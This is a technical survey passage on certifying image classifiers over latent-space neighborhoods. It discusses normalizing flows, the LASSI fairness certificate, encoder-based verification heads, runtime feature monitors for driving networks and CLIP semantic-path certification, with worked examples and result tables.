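A latent ball can contain images of more than one class. A classifier that labels all of them correctly then fails certification because its answer changes inside the ball, and a classifier that passes must be wrong on some of them. GCert's digit results raise this problem because a larger range of rotation counts as better, yet a "1" turned by 90 degrees is a horizontal dash that many people would not call a 1.

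This error is hard to avoid at any substantial radius. Fawzi and colleagues' upper bound on robustness applies even to a perfect classifier, so with ten equally common classes, at least half of random latent vectors lie within about 0.36 of another whose image belongs to a different class.

A ball can also leave out harmless changes. Suppose one latent number alters the shape of a digit and turns a 3 into an 8 after 0.5 units, while another sets the brightness, which ordinary lighting varies by 3 units either way. A ball of radius 0.4 contains no 8s, but it covers less than a seventh of the ordinary range of brightness. Covering the full range requires a radius of 3, which includes many 8s, so no single radius avoids both errors.

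A box that allows 0.4 units of shape and 3 units of brightness would avoid both problems. GCert can set a separate limit for each direction, and Wong and Kolter scale each latent number by a spread that their network learns. With normalizing flows, one can also compute exactly how much the map stretches each direction. But a box helps only if shape and brightness have separate latent numbers, and someone still has to choose the limits.

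People can test for the first error, where the region includes images whose class has changed, by labeling images drawn at random from it. If 300 draws all keep their class, then with 95% confidence less than 1% of the region has changed class, but a single image that has changed is enough to make a proof fail or certify a mistake. The second error, where the region leaves out harmless changes, shows up when two real photographs differ only in a harmless way but the latent vector of the second falls outside the region around the first.

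## Normalizing flows, which can represent every image

We can check whether a photograph's latent vector lies in the certified region only if the photograph has one. With a GAN or an autoencoder, almost no photograph has a latent vector that reproduces it exactly, but with a normalizing flow every image does. A normalizing flow is an invertible map F from images to latent vectors, and its inverse, g = F⁻¹, is the generator. The latent vector has as many numbers as the image has pixel values, far more than in the face autoencoders.

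### One coupling layer and its inverse

Many image flows consist of affine coupling layers. Such a layer splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂, and computes

y₁ = x₁

y₂ = x₂·exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁),

where s and t are neural networks and the multiplication goes number by number. The inverse is

x₁ = y₁

x₂ = (y₂ − t(y₁))·exp(−s(y₁)).

The inverse evaluates s and t on y₁, which the layer left unchanged, so neither function has to be invertible and both can be as complicated as one likes. For example, if the input is (1, 2), exp(s(1)) = 2 and t(1) = 3, then the output is (1, 2 × 2 + 3) = (1, 7), and the inverse recovers the second coordinate as (7 − 3)/2 = 2.

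A single layer leaves x₁ as it was, so a flow stacks many layers and rearranges or mixes the numbers between them. Training maximizes the probability density that the flow gives to the training images,

log p(x) = log p_Z(F(x)) + log|det ∂F/∂x|,

where p_Z is usually the standard normal density. The last term measures how much F expands volume around x. For a coupling layer it is just the sum of the outputs of s, which makes it cheap to compute.

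For any image x, the latent vector z = F(x) gives g(z) = x, so the representation error δ is zero. Arjovsky and Bottou's argument that a generator's range has no volume doesn't apply, because the latent space has as many dimensions as the image space. But δ is also zero for a flow with random weights, and for the trivial flow g(z) = z, whose latent balls are pixel balls. So a zero representation error doesn't show that the flow has learned anything about photographs.

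### Why exact reconstruction helps

In *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021) encoded a picture, changed its latent vector slightly and decoded the result. They did this to improve training data for classifiers, not to produce certificates. Because a flow reconstructs pictures exactly, every small region around the latent vector decodes to a region around the picture itself, and the decoded image approaches the original as the latent change shrinks to zero.

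A normalizing flow F is invertible, so the images decoded from a latent ball around F(x) always include x. With an autoencoder, the decoded images approach the reconstruction of x as the ball shrinks, and the reconstruction may be some distance from x. This is why none of the face certificates by Mirman and colleagues covered the photograph that the test started from.

On CIFAR-10, a classifier that Yüksel and colleagues trained on such pictures reached 96.6% accuracy, compared with 94.2% for an earlier method that perturbs the latent vectors of an inexact model and 95.2% for the usual flips and rotations. They suspect that inexact encoding limited the earlier method's accuracy, but the two generative models also differ in other ways, and the researchers leave isolating the effect of exactness to future work.

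### A fairness certificate built on a flow

Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, used exactness in a proof. Their method, LASSI, certifies individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people alike. A regulator might demand, for example, that a classifier give the same answer for a person whatever the person's skin tone. Peychev and colleagues define the set of similar images in the latent space of Glow, a flow made of affine coupling layers:

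S(x) = {F(x) + t·a : |t| ≤ ε}.

The vector a is the attribute direction. For pale skin, it is the average latent vector of the photographs labeled pale minus the average for all the others. With ε = 1, the segment extends by this whole difference in both directions.

A network R then turns a latent vector into a list of 512 numbers, and a linear classifier C produces the answer from that list. During training, Peychev and colleagues draw ten random points on each segment and penalize the largest distance between R's output at those points and its output at F(x). The certificate for a photograph x takes four steps:

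1. Encode the photograph as z = F(x).
2. Draw many random numbers n with standard deviation 0.65 and compute R(z + n·a) for each. Find a small ball that contains at least half of the results, and use its center r as the smoothed output. This procedure, center smoothing, also gives a distance d₁ such that the smoothed output of every point on the segment lies within d₁ of r.
3. Apply ordinary randomized smoothing to C, with noise on the 512 numbers. This gives a radius d₂ around r within which the majority vote can't change.
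4. If d₁ < d₂, every image in the set gets the same answer as x.

Step 2 fails with probability at most 1% and step 3 with probability at most 0.1%, so the certificate holds with probability at least 98.9%.

The proof requires the flow to be exactly invertible because the finished system receives images, not latent vectors. When it receives x′ = g(z′), where z′ is on the segment, the proof applies only if encoding x′ gives z′. An autoencoder's encoder might return a vector off the segment, where nothing has been proved.

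LASSI also avoids the problem with Wong and Kolter's smoothing, where the vote on a foggy photograph had no proven connection to the vote on the clear one. In LASSI, adding noise n·a to a latent vector already shifted by t·a is the same as adding (t + n)·a to the original vector, just as with noise on pixels.

Without the special training, d₁ is too large, averaging 33.4 for pale skin on a validation set. At a noise level of 10, which worked best for this classifier, the largest possible d₂ from 100,000 votes is about 38, and a d₂ above 33.4 requires a vote share of about 99.96%. Only 1% of the validation portraits passed.

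### Certified rates on faces

The main tests used 312 CelebA portraits of 64 by 64 pixels, and the classifier had to detect a smile. The table shows the share of portraits with a certificate, averaged over five training runs. In the middle column, the classifier also trained on random images from the segments, but without the distance penalty.

| Attribute varied | Ordinary training | Extra images from the segments | LASSI |
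|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 0.6% | 12.2% | 98.0% |
| Youth | 38.2% | 43.0% | 98.8% |
| Blond hair | 3.4% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| Heavy makeup | 0.4% | 13.7% | 91.3% |
| Pale skin, youth and blond hair together | 0.0% | 3.6% | 86.5% |

Accuracy was about 86% in every case. A standard network working directly on the pixels got 90.9%, so using the flow's latent vectors loses some accuracy. On portraits of 128 by 128 pixels, LASSI's rate for pale skin fell to 70.6%, with large differences between training runs.

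Peychev and colleagues also tested FairFace, a collection of portraits balanced by race, with the label "Black" as the attribute and ε = 0.5. LASSI certified 95.0% of portraits when the classifier only had to decide whether someone was older than 30. When it had to choose among all nine age groups, LASSI certified 65.9%, although only 41.5% of the answers were correct. A certificate requires only that the answer stay the same, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would get one for every portrait.

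The certified rate depends heavily on how one computes the attribute direction. For the ordinarily trained smile classifier and pale skin, the rate was 0.6% with the difference of averages, 34.0% with a direction taken from a linear classifier that predicts paleness from the latent vector, and 89.0% with a third method that tries to account for correlated attributes. The segments differ in length and in what else changes along them. The difference of averages, for example, includes every way in which portraits labeled pale differ from the others, even those unrelated to skin. So two people who ask for fairness "with respect to pale skin" may get very different guarantees.

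Peychev and colleagues tested whether the certificates carry over to true variations, which requires pictures of the same thing with one attribute changed. CelebA has none, so they used computer-drawn shapes, each available in 15 orientations. The classifier predicted the shape's color, and the certificate covered orientation. LASSI certified 81.3% of 300 pictures. The classifier's answers varied across the 15 true orientations for only 0.3% of the pictures, and no version of those pictures had a certificate. This is the right kind of test, but 0.3% of 300 is one picture, so the test had only one chance to find a wrong certificate.

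Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that a person might see an image as similar to x even though its latent vector lies outside S(x). A flow gives every such image a latent vector, but S(x) is only a line segment in a space of 12,288 dimensions, so the latent vector of a second photograph of the same person with a deeper tan will almost certainly not lie on it.

### Which images a latent ball contains

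A flow's range contains every photograph and every image of random noise, so knowing that a real image is in the range is uninformative. The certificate's coverage of real images depends entirely on the latent neighborhood.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the generator's Jacobian J near it is diag(10, 0.1). The generator then stretches the first latent direction by a factor of 10 and shrinks the second to a tenth, so a latent ball of radius 1 becomes an ellipse that extends 10 pixel units along the first axis and 0.1 along the second.

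- A change of 5 units along the first axis has latent length 5/10 = 0.5, so it is inside the ball.
- A change of 0.5 units along the second axis has latent length 0.5/0.1 = 5, so it is outside.

The change that the certificate leaves out is ten times smaller than the one it includes. Covering the smaller change would take a radius of 5, which would also allow changes of 50 units along the first axis. The same dilemma arose with the shape and brightness of a digit.

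The training objective doesn't rule out such uneven stretching. At a given latent vector, the density depends on J only through its determinant, which here is 10 × 0.1 = 1, the same as for a flow that doesn't stretch at all.

Yüksel and colleagues measured uneven stretching in a real flow. They perturbed the latent vectors of CIFAR-10 test images, which have 3,072 numbers each, in two ways. One was to add random noise with each number limited to ±0.25. I estimate from the normal distribution that this noise has a length of about 10 in latent space.

 

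This moved the pictures by 4.18 in pixel distance on average, or about 0.4 per unit of latent length. In the other, they searched for the change of latent length at most 1 that most confused a classifier, which moved the pictures by 4.61, or at least 4.6 per unit. The pixel distance per unit of latent length therefore differed by a factor of about ten between directions.

The same experiments put an upper bound on the share of test pictures that could be certified at latent radius 1. The search cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy from about 95% to 58.8%. A classifier trained on such latent changes kept 76.4% accuracy, so no verifier could certify its label as correct for more than 76.4% of the test pictures. A classifier trained against pixel attacks did worst, at 36.2%.

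A flow makes it easy to check whether a certificate covers a particular real change. Given two photographs x and x̃ of the same street, one clear and one foggy, we can encode both and compare ‖F(x̃) − F(x)‖ with the certified radius. Other generators require a search, which may miss the nearest image. We still need the pairs of photographs, and the comparison is only as accurate as the computer's evaluation of F.

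### Inverses that fail in practice

Computers round numbers, so a flow that is mathematically invertible may not be invertible when it runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a stack of coupling layers that each multiply x₂ by 0.1 and add 0.123456789. Each layer makes the difference between two values of x₂ ten times smaller. 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven digits, so after eight layers or so, two different inputs can end up as the same number, and no inverse can separate them.

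The inverse can magnify a rounding error by up to its Lipschitz constant. Behrmann and colleagues prove that this constant is globally bounded for additive coupling layers, which only shift x₂, but not for affine layers, which also scale it.

They then encoded and decoded pictures with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 pictures from each of the other sources. The table shows how often the reconstruction error was infinite.

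| Pictures | Infinite error |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| House numbers | 0% |
| Photographs of places | 24.9% |
| Textures | 37.0% |
| Small ImageNet-style photographs | 38.9% |
| Three kinds of random noise | 100% |

This model had no usable latent vector for a quarter or more of the pictures in three collections of real images. Those pictures were unfamiliar to the model, and a user would most want a flow's exactness on unfamiliar pictures. Behrmann and colleagues also found badly reconstructed inputs within one brightness step of training pictures, though they had to search for them.

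A residual flow, which limits the Lipschitz constant of each layer, never failed in this way. But its average error on CIFAR-10 was higher, at 0.029 compared with 0.00006 for Glow.

A certificate like LASSI's covers only the segment. Even the harmless rounding from saving a generated image with the usual 256 brightness levels shifts its latent vector a little, almost certainly off the segment. A certificate over a thin tube around the segment would fix this.

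### Gaps between kinds of image

Stability also conflicts with accuracy when the data and the latent distribution have different shapes, for example when the data fall into separate clusters while the normal distribution is one connected piece. Cornish, Caterini and colleagues (2019) prove in *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* that a model can then approximate the data arbitrarily well only if its bi-Lipschitz constant grows without limit. This constant is the larger of the Lipschitz constants of the map and its inverse.

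A one-dimensional example shows why. Let the latent numbers follow a standard normal distribution, and let the data be spread evenly over the intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2. A continuous generator must cross the empty gap between −1 and 1. If only 1% of latent numbers are to land in the gap, they must come from an interval around 0 that is about 0.025 wide. The generator has to stretch this interval to a width of 2, a factor of about 80. Reducing the share to 0.1% requires a factor of about 800.

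A latent ball of radius 0.02 around 0 would then contain the whole gap and points from both clusters. In the middle of a cluster, a ball of the same radius would cover a width of about 0.025. If the clusters are two kinds of image, the same certified radius describes neighborhoods of very different sizes, depending on where the photograph's latent vector lies.

Residual flows need many layers to stretch this much. In Cornish and colleagues' two-dimensional tests, a flow with 10 layers put visible probability in the gaps, and one with 100 layers did better. They propose replacing the single invertible map with a continuous family of invertible maps. This fits such data better, but each map gives an image a different latent vector, so a certificate would have to cover all of them.

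### Pixel patterns more than content

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that a flow trained on ImageNet assigned higher likelihood to portraits and house numbers than to ImageNet photographs. They trace this to the coupling layers. Training favors a large scale s, but scaling up x₂ produces large latent values, which are improbable. With a large s, a layer can keep these values small only where its shift t nearly cancels x₂, so it learns to predict one half of the pixels from the other half.

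In a common design, the two halves alternate like the squares of a checkerboard, so the flow can predict a pixel from its neighbors, which usually have a similar color. This works about as well on a house number as on a face. The flow's latent vectors also resemble the images they encode. Kirichenko and colleagues could recognize the outline of a handwritten digit in its latent vector, even though the flow was trained only on clothing.

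This weakens an obvious way to improve a latent neighborhood. Yüksel and colleagues suggest using the flow's density to check strictly that a perturbed image is realistic, but if a flow trained on street scenes gives high density to smooth pictures of any kind, the check will let many irrelevant images through. Their transfer test fits this account. A classifier trained on few labeled house numbers reached 81.2% accuracy with ordinary training, 86.9% with perturbations from a flow trained on house numbers, and 90.5% with perturbations from one trained on CIFAR-10.

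Kirichenko and colleagues reduced the problem by narrowing the networks s and t so that they couldn't copy local detail. This worked for a flow trained on clothing and tested on digits, but a flow trained on portraits still gave slightly higher likelihood to house numbers than to portraits. Flows trained on a classifier's internal features instead of pixels did much better. But such a flow is invertible only between features and latent vectors, so different images with the same features share one latent vector.

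### The flows of 2025 and 2026

According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, researchers turned away from flows around 2022 because diffusion and autoregressive models usually made better pictures, but the newer flows TarFlow and STARFlow have narrowed the gap. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (2026) describes the recent models as stacks of transformer blocks. Each block goes through an image patch by patch and computes a scale and a shift for each patch from the patches before it. The arithmetic is that of an affine coupling layer, so the models still have an exact inverse and their scales can still be very small.

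Cornish and colleagues' theorem also holds for these models, because it makes no assumption about architecture. *STARFlow* (2025) presents a proof that three or more such blocks can approximate any continuous density. The two results are compatible because the STARFlow proof concerns how closely a flow can fit the data and gives no bound on how much the flow must stretch space to do so.

The other two limits rest on experiments with older models. Behrmann and colleagues did not study autoregressive flows, and Kirichenko and colleagues only conjecture that their findings extend beyond coupling layers. New measurements are needed to determine whether current flows can decode unfamiliar photographs correctly, or represent their content any better than the older models did.

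STARFlow and *SimFlow* (2025) train the flow in the latent space of an autoencoder instead of on pixels. These flows are exact only for the autoencoder's latent vectors, so the decoder's representation error comes back. *FARMER* (2025) still trains on pixels.

Newer latent-space certificates mostly use generators other than flows, such as the GANs of Zhang and colleagues and the autoencoder of Parameshwaran and Wang. VeriFlow, by Abu Zaid and colleagues, is an exception that uses a flow to restrict a verifier's search to probable inputs. For images, that restriction is only as good as the flow's estimate of which images are probable.

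## Certifying through encoders instead of generators

A flow gives every photograph a latent vector, but its latent space must be as large as the image. Hanspal and Lomuscio avoid this size requirement by using an encoder instead. They attach it to the classifier under test and certify every image that the encoder maps into a chosen region of latent space, so the verifier never handles a generated image.

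### Three objections to putting a decoder first

GenProve, which produced the face certificates, uses a decoder to turn the latent neighborhood into images, which the classifier then labels. Hanspal and Lomuscio raise three objections to this approach.

The latent neighborhood may not match the change the user has in mind. It can contain latent vectors that don't correspond to any intended image, and it may leave out the latent vectors of some intended images.

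The decoder's images may also be blurrier or less varied than photographs, so a classifier can look invariant to a change only because the decoder doesn't draw that change. Suppose a gender classifier changes its answer whenever a person puts on glasses, but the decoder never draws glasses, either because the encoder gives portraits of the same person with and without glasses the same latent vector or because the decoder is too weak. Every decoded image then shows a bare face, the classifier's answer stays constant, and the verifier proves that glasses make no difference.

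The last objection is cost, because the verifier has to push the neighborhood through the decoder and the whole classifier.

Hanspal and Lomuscio designed their method to remove the decoder's influence and most of the computation. They write that it does not solve the mismatch between the neighborhood and the intended change.

### An invertible head on the network's own features

Write the classifier as N(x) = H(F(x)). The early layers F turn an image into a list of features, and the task head H turns the features into class scores. The method adds an encoding head E, an invertible map from the features to a latent vector of the same length, so the encoder is e(x) = E(F(x)). It then works as follows:

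1. Train E together with a decoder, usually as a variational autoencoder, so that nearby latent vectors decode to similar images.
2. Choose a latent neighborhood Z.
3. Have the verifier prove that H(E⁻¹(z)) = y for all z in Z.
4. If the proof fails, decode the counterexample so that a person can look at it.

Step 3 applies directly to unmodified real images. If e(x) = z lies in Z, then F(x) = E⁻¹(z), so N(x) = H(E⁻¹(z)) = y. The argument doesn't use a representation error or a Lipschitz constant.

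In the earlier two-pixel example, the score was x₁ + 10·x₂ − 0.5. Let the single feature be x₁ + 10·x₂, let E leave it unchanged, and let H subtract 0.5. The certificate over z in [1, 2] still holds. The classifier gets the input (1.5, −0.2) wrong, although it is only 0.2 from the certified generated point (1.5, 0). Its latent value is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which is outside [1, 2], so we can tell that the certificate doesn't apply to it. The certificate covers the infinite strip of inputs where x₁ + 10·x₂ is between 1 and 2. This includes (−8.5, 1), which has a latent value of 1.5 but is about 10 units from (1.5, 0).

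The result for the glasses example also changes. If the classifier gives the two portraits different answers, their features must differ, because the features are H's only input. Since E is invertible, their latent vectors differ too. The proof then correctly fails for any neighborhood that contains both vectors. If the two portraits share a latent vector, the classifier gives them the same answer.

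A provably stable answer can still be wrong, as with projection onto a generator's range. If the early layers ignore a pedestrian at the edge of the picture, the same certificate covers the street with and without the pedestrian.

Hanspal and Lomuscio got good reconstructions with a single-layer encoding head. They tried fully connected layers with invertible activations, and coupling layers like those in flows. They had to simplify the coupling layers' scale and shift networks because standard verifiers don't support the usual versions. A variational autoencoder normally draws its latent vector at random from the mean and spread that its encoder returns. Because no function can undo a random draw, Hanspal and Lomuscio define Z over the means and spreads themselves.

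### Segments, axes and regions

Hanspal and Lomuscio define three kinds of neighborhood:

- A segment joins the latent vectors of two images, such as a face and its mirror image, as in GenProve.
- An axis changes one latent number by up to ε in either direction, within the range that the number normally takes. Training ties that number to one attribute, so that 0 might mean no glasses and 1 glasses.
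- A region changes every latent number by up to ε at once.

(Their formula for the segment lets each latent number vary separately, which would describe a box with the two vectors at opposite corners. The text calls it a path, and a box of that size would be far harder to verify than the regions they tried.)

The main test was whether a small gender classifier's answer stays constant on the segment between a face and its mirror image. It used 64-by-64-pixel CelebA portraits and 100 queries that the classifier got right. The table compares three decoder pipelines with four encoding heads. A larger head sits earlier in the classifier, so the verifier must handle more of the classifier's layers.

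| Pipeline | Activations to verify | Proved | Failed | Undecided | Seconds per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 |
| Deeper decoder | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 |
| ResNet-18 decoder | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | none proved |
| Head, 32 latent numbers | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Head, 64 latent numbers | 192 | 94 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Head, 192 latent numbers | 576 | 88 | 12 | 0 | 1.1 |
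| Head, 392 latent numbers | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 |

The speedup carries over to larger networks. With ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 classifiers for faces, traffic signs and rendered objects, the verifier proved between 92 and 96 of 100 queries, in under five seconds each. The decoder's quality seems to have little effect on how many queries the verifier proves. On portraits of 128 by 128 pixels, it proved 95 queries for a head whose decoder had an error of 0.23 per pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1, and 96 for a head whose decoder had an error of 0.04.

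The counts of 99 and 61, however, measure different properties. The small decoder left no query undecided, so its 39 failures are decoded images that the classifier does label differently. A gradient search for errors along the segments gave similar results, cutting accuracy from 92% to 64.2% through the small decoder but only to 91% through the smallest head. The gap may arise because the decoder draws half-turned faces that no camera would see, or because the head's path misses the features that a half-turned face would produce. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

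There is a geometric reason to expect high counts from a late head. Suppose E and H are each a single linear layer. Then E⁻¹ maps the segment to the straight line between F(x₁) and F(x₂), whatever weights E has learned. Each class of a linear classifier occupies a convex set of features, so if both ends get the right label, every point between them does too, and no verifier is needed. The smallest head, with 64 activations to verify, is not far from this case. The midpoint of the line is the average of two lists of features, like the double exposure that made the convex verifiers fail. Averaging makes the proof easy here, but the averaged features may not be ones that any real face produces.

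The verifier could often prove that the label holds over almost the whole range of a trained latent axis. For untrained axes, it could do so only for much smaller ε. With more latent axes, training one to reliably produce the intended change became harder, and a separate detector found that change in fewer of the decoded images.

Regions were much harder to verify. With the 32-number heads, the largest ε the verifier could prove was 0.01, and it did so for under 10% of queries.

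When a proof fails, the latent counterexample is genuine for H but may not correspond to an image that fools the classifier. Only 34% of the CelebA counterexamples still caused an error after being decoded and run through the full classifier, compared with 85% for traffic signs and 70% for FashionMNIST. A short gradient search from each counterexample raised these shares to 100%, 92% and 96%. For CelebA, the search took a median of about 3 steps, compared with 174 from an ordinary starting point. The counterexamples therefore tend to be close to real errors, but about two thirds of the exact CelebA counterexamples may have features that no face produces.

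### Checking an image when it arrives

A user can test whether the certificate covers a new photograph x by computing e(x) and checking whether it lies in Z. This adds almost no computation, since the classifier computes F(x) anyway.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) proposed such checks before Hanspal and Lomuscio published their method. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* studied an Audi network that takes a camera image and returns a car's next waypoint and orientation. The team wanted to prove, for example, that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They trained a small extra network to recognize right-hand bends from the features of a late layer. The verifier then looked for features that this extra network labels as a right-hand bend and that lead to steering far left. If no possible features do both, the property holds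 for every image, because every image produces some list of features.

That version of the proof usually fails, because the set of all features includes those of meaningless images. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded the smallest and largest value of each feature on the training images, and sometimes of the difference between neighboring features, and ran the proof only within these limits. A monitor in the car warns when a new image produces features outside these limits. Using data from one stretch of the German A9 highway, they proved the property about steering far left. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight in a right-hand bend, and they suspect the cause is the network itself.

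The proof also depends on the bend detector. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a bend and the detector misses it. The proof does not cover those images, so Cheng and colleagues claim the property only with probability 1 − γ.

By the time the monitor runs, the network has nearly computed its answer, so one could also check the answer directly. The advantage of the proof is that engineers learn before deployment that the bad output can't occur when the monitor raises no alarm. They can also run the monitor on new recordings, and the share of images that pass is the certificate's coverage on that road. With a generator, they would have to estimate coverage from distances.

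Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021) built their process around such a check in *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*. Their classifier shares an encoder with a generative model, and they verify only the layers after the encoder. The buyer receives a sheet that lists a verified range for each latent dimension, such as head pose, and uses the classifier only on images whose codes fall within those ranges.

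The ranges on the sheet are wider than the intervals that were proved. Each proof covers an interval around the code of one training image, with the other latent numbers held fixed. To get a single range, Bharadhwaj and colleagues take the average of the lower ends minus one standard deviation and the average of the upper ends plus one standard deviation. Suppose two training images have codes 0 and 4 and each proof covers 0.5 either way. The lower ends are −0.5 and 3.5, with an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2, so the range starts at −0.5. The same calculation for the upper ends gives 4.5. A new image with code 2 passes the check, but neither proof covers it. Even an image with code 0.2, which is inside the first interval, has no guarantee if its other latent numbers differ from those of the training image.

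They also tested how certified images of towers hold up when the brightness changes in pixel space. Of 1,000 images, 96 were open to attack, which they take as evidence that the certificates carry over. It is also evidence that the certificates don't carry over completely, although the verifier is conservative and may have overestimated the number. In another test, they trained on one hospital dataset and classified 5,000 chest X-rays from another. Accuracy for pneumonia was 84%, compared with 80% for a classifier trained against pixel changes. They suggest that more of the new X-rays fell in the verified range, but they don't report what share did.

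A monitor also needs testing on images it should reject. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) conclude in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* that engineers should design monitors rigorously and that data from outside the intended conditions is important for this.

The neighborhoods that Hanspal and Lomuscio certified are too thin to be useful for checking whether a certificate covers a new photograph. As with LASSI, the photograph's latent vector will almost never lie exactly on a certified segment. To fall in a region with ε = 0.01, a second photograph would have to match the first to within 0.01 in every latent coordinate.

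### Whether a turned head lands on the segment

The guarantee covers every image whose latent vector is on the segment, but a photograph of the same person at a 20-degree angle may not be one of those images. Hanspal and Lomuscio don't solve this problem, but they measure how far off the segments are.

Researchers made pictures of the same object at intermediate stages of a change, using traffic signs, clothing and rendered 3D models. They encoded each picture, measured its distance from the line segment between the encodings of the first and last stages, and divided by the square root of the number of latent dimensions. For most queries, the distances were small compared with those in an untrained latent space. They were smaller still when training pushed the encoder and decoder to undo each other, or when a network that detects fake images guided the path.

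Even the lowest value marked on their chart, 0.3, means a typical miss of 0.3 in each latent number. That is 30 times the largest ε that the verifier could prove for any region, so the verifier seems unable to certify a tube around the segment wide enough to hold such pictures.

Hanspal and Lomuscio also note that the verification results hardly changed between these versions of the latent space. Paths that followed the intermediate poses more closely got about the same results as paths that followed them less closely, so a high count of proved segments isn't evidence that the segments follow real poses. They cite Wong and Kolter's Theorem 1 in support of axes and regions, but a low average loss doesn't establish where the encoder maps a particular photograph. The same limit applies to Wu and colleagues' use of the theorem.

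### A network that helps define its own specification

The early layers F belong to the network under test, but they also help determine which images the certificate covers. Hanspal and Lomuscio anticipate this objection and treat F and E together as an ordinary encoder, with E⁻¹ as a substitute that takes less computation than decoding an image and running F on it. Seen this way, the method has the same form as the decoder pipelines.

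The certificate is sound regardless of how F was obtained, because the proof holds for every image with a latent vector in Z. But unlike an ordinary encoder, F depends on the classifier, and this dependence has consequences.

A network can't be tested on information it has discarded. Cheng and colleagues tried to train a detector for vehicles in adjacent lanes on the late features of the Audi network, and it did little better than chance. They think the network had discarded the information as irrelevant to its output. A user can't state a guarantee about traffic in the next lane in terms of those features. Hanspal and Lomuscio also find that a head near the end of a network may not train well for this reason. They suggest attaching the head earlier, which makes the proof harder, or training the classifier as part of the pipeline, but then the certificate applies to a different classifier.

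Certificates from encoding heads are also harder to compare across classifiers. When two classifiers share a decoder, their certificates cover the same images. With encoding heads, each classifier has its own latent space, so "99 of 100" for one and "94 of 100" for another refer to different sets of images. A network that gave all faces nearly the same features would pass nearly every query. Its low accuracy on test photographs would reveal the problem, but a network that discarded only some information, such as everything near the edge of the picture, might lose little accuracy and be easier to certify.

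### Paths between text prompts

Vision-language models provide an encoder that is separate from the classifier and whose latent space also represents text. CLIP, the best-known example, was trained on captioned images. Its image encoder and text encoder both output vectors of length 1, called embeddings, in the same space. To classify an image, CLIP embeds a caption for each label, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding.

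*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska et al., 2024) uses CLIP to state properties of a separate classifier, for example that whatever it labels a truck should resemble "wheels" more than "ears". It fits a linear map with an offset from the classifier's features to CLIP's image embeddings and verifies the properties in CLIP's space. The map only approximates CLIP's embedding of an image, so a proved statement about wheels applies to the map's output.

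Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, certify CLIP itself along a path that two prompts define. For a picture of gyoza, a kind of dumpling, the prompts might be "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The method has four steps:

1. Embed both prompts. All combinations of the two vectors form a two-dimensional plane, the semantic plane. Let e₁ and e₂ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 in it.
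2. Split the picture's embedding into a part in the plane, of length r, and a remainder z⊥ perpendicular to it.
3. Rotate the part in the plane toward the target prompt and leave the remainder alone. At angle φ, the path is at γ(φ) = r(cos φ·e₁ + sin φ·e₂) + z⊥.
4. For each pair of labels, the difference in score along the path is A cos φ + B sin φ + C, where A, B and C are constants. Solve for the angles at which it is zero, and sort them. The label can change only at those angles.

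For example, with A = 0.03, B = −0.04 and C = 0.01, the difference falls from 0.04 at φ = 0 to zero at about 48 degrees. The result is exact and needs no verifier because everything after the image encoder is linear.

Yang and colleagues rescale the angle to an extent from 0 to 1. In the gyoza example, the label stays "gyoza" up to an extent of 0.77 and then changes to "samosa". When the target is a "soft" photo of gyoza, the label changes to "dumplings" at 0.63. These numbers are fractions of the angle to the target, not measurements of how triangular or soft the food looks. Yang and colleagues point out that such qualities have no natural scale, so they end the path at the direction of either the target prompt or a reference picture.

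The classifier's change to "samosa" may be correct. It would be an error if the path ended at a triangular gyoza, but the dataset photographs closest to the end of the path include samosas, with similarities of about 0.91 to 0.92, so the path may end at something closer to a samosa than to a gyoza. Test generators for image classifiers have the same problem when they alter a digit so much that its true class changes too, because the classifier's new answer may then be correct.

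### Tests on image sequences

To test whether the paths follow visible changes, Yang and colleagues collected image sequences that each show a gradual change. They fitted a smooth arc through the embeddings of each sequence and compared the share of the arc on which the label stays constant with the same share of the certified path. The table shows the average difference between the two shares for some of the tests, so lower is better. The baseline, Sotoudeh and Thakur's ExactLine, follows a straight line between the first and last images.

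| Images | Change | ExactLine | Path to a text prompt | Path to a reference image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pets | Texture | 18.1% | 7.4% | 6.7% |
| Generated food | Color | 9.3% | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Real cars | Color | 32.8% | 11.3% | 6.2% |
| Real food | Shape | 14.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real aircraft | Viewpoint | 31.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% |
| Real aircraft | Background | 13.0% | 14.9% | 11.0% |

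The path to a prompt usually did better than the straight line, with exceptions such as the generated food and the aircraft backgrounds. The table leaves out most of the zeros. In eight of the 24 tests on real images, the path to a reference image had a difference of exactly 0.0%. Yang and colleagues caution that this can happen when the label never changes along the real sequence, and the test then reveals little about where the boundary lies.

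The sequences are not independent of the method. Multimodal language models generated the artificial images, and the team discarded those with severe artifacts or unwanted changes. For the real images, CLIP ranked groups of photographs by similarity to each prompt, and the team picked images by hand from the top groups. The order of the images therefore comes partly from the same similarity that defines the path, which favors agreement between the order and the path.

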